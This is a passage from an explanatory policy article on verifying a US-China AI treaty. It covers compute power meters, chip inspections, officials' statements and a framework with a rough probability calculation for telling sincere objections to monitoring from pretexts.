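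The origin of its chips is an especially awkward subject for China. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to the country. A power meter can't identify a chip's maker, but dividing the power reading by the declared number of chips would give the average power per chip, which might not fit the declared model. Inspectors who visited to count the chips could also read the labels. China could therefore have a strong motive to refuse monitoring even if it was obeying the AI treaty and had no technique worth protecting. Negotiators could weaken that motive with an amnesty for chips installed before the treaty. Baker and colleagues also suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries.

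Some Chinese computing takes place abroad, where a meter in China wouldn't record it. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The U.S. government is already demanding information about some of China's computing without offering any about its own.

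A state might also be hiding an undeclared training run or some other breach of the treaty, and it would be unlikely to admit this when it could cite its companies' trade secrets instead. The United States has fewer chips of doubtful origin to hide, but it could have unreleased models or intelligence projects that it doesn't want China to learn about.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Public statements since September have been about talks and warnings. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, described the dialogue as grounded in respect, fairness and reciprocity and called for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'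 for global governance*).

On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

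Press accounts of these statements mention no meters, inspections or other means of checking. The promise about military decisions would be among the hardest to check, since Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. Experts interviewed by VOA expect a system for reporting incidents but not comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks even that system will last only if the two sides protect the sensitive information passed through it.

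Both governments have objected more openly to limits on AI than to sensors that would monitor it. Beijing opposes measures that could stop it from catching up (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Amodei's September essay gave Beijing an example by calling for both cooperation with China on slowing AI development and continued restrictions on chip sales. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like under such restrictions (WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). In its account of the Shenzhen summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but this came days after the new American rule, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

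A government that says it won't accept limits because it wants to lead or catch up is giving its real reason, or at least isn't using fear of leaks from sensors as a pretext. Its motives would be harder to judge if it accepted a limit in principle but rejected every way of checking it.

### Telling a sincere objection from a pretext

Four questions would help other states judge such a refusal. The answers for the United States and China are tentative, because neither has had to respond to a concrete proposal.

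| Question | United States | China | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept jointly built or host-inspected sensors? | Untested with a rival | Untested | A cheater could accept meters at declared sites and train elsewhere |
| Does it propose another way to answer the same question? | Testing exchanges and an incident channel, which don't measure compute | The same, plus a role for the UN | A state could propose a method it knows will fail |
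| Does it object to particular readings or to any reading? | Mainly to limits so far | Mainly to limits so far | A cautious security service might reject every foreign device |
| Do its companies publish what it calls secret? | Often capacity, seldom recipes | Often weights and recipes, seldom total hardware | Companies choose what to publish for their own reasons |

The closest American evidence on jointly built devices is Anthropic's experiment with Britain's AI Security Institute, but Britain is an ally. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended a consortium to develop verification technology, a fully verifiable data center, and efforts by intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor other countries' computing without their consent. A complaint from Washington that today's taps are unsafe would be more believable if it funded the consortium and the data center. If it pursued only monitoring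 without consent, Beijing would have reason to doubt that it wanted mutual verification.

Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But no outside evaluator has a continuing role during training. Beijing evidently accepts intrusive inspection by its own officials, so it could offer to share their findings as a partial alternative to outside monitoring. Washington couldn't check those findings without some independent measurement.

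What companies have already published would weaken some excuses for refusing monitoring, but not others. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of leading models, so China would struggle to refuse power meters on the grounds that they would reveal those models' sizes. It could still claim that its total chip stocks were sensitive. American companies publicize their sites' megawatts, which weakens any claim that the sites' capacity is secret, but they hide their run schedules, which a meter would partly reveal.

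A rough calculation shows why no single answer is conclusive. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a state is cheating, or odds of 1 to 4. Each answer multiplies the odds by the share of cheating states that would give it, divided by the share of honest states that would. If 80 percent of cheating states and 40 percent of honest states would reject a jointly built meter, a rejection doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance. These shares are invented, but some honest states have nervous security services, so the share of honest states that would reject the meter can't be close to zero.

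Four independent signs of that strength would raise the chance of cheating to 80 percent. The signs aren't independent, because one suspicious general could be responsible for all four. If they amounted to only two independent signs, the chance would be 50 percent. Changes in the state's position over time may be better evidence of its motives. A sincere objector should soften once the other side addresses its complaint, whereas a state that wants no monitoring will probably find another problem.

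A treaty could also make a state's motives for refusing monitoring matter less. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define refusal itself as a procedural violation. Presuming guilt whenever a state refused any device would punish states for rejecting taps that nobody has properly tested. It would be fairer to apply the presumption to coarse meters at civilian sites, and extend it to taps only after both sides had tried to break them. A host that disliked the meters could avoid the presumption by offering another measurement that could be used to settle the same question, as Brazil did at Resende.
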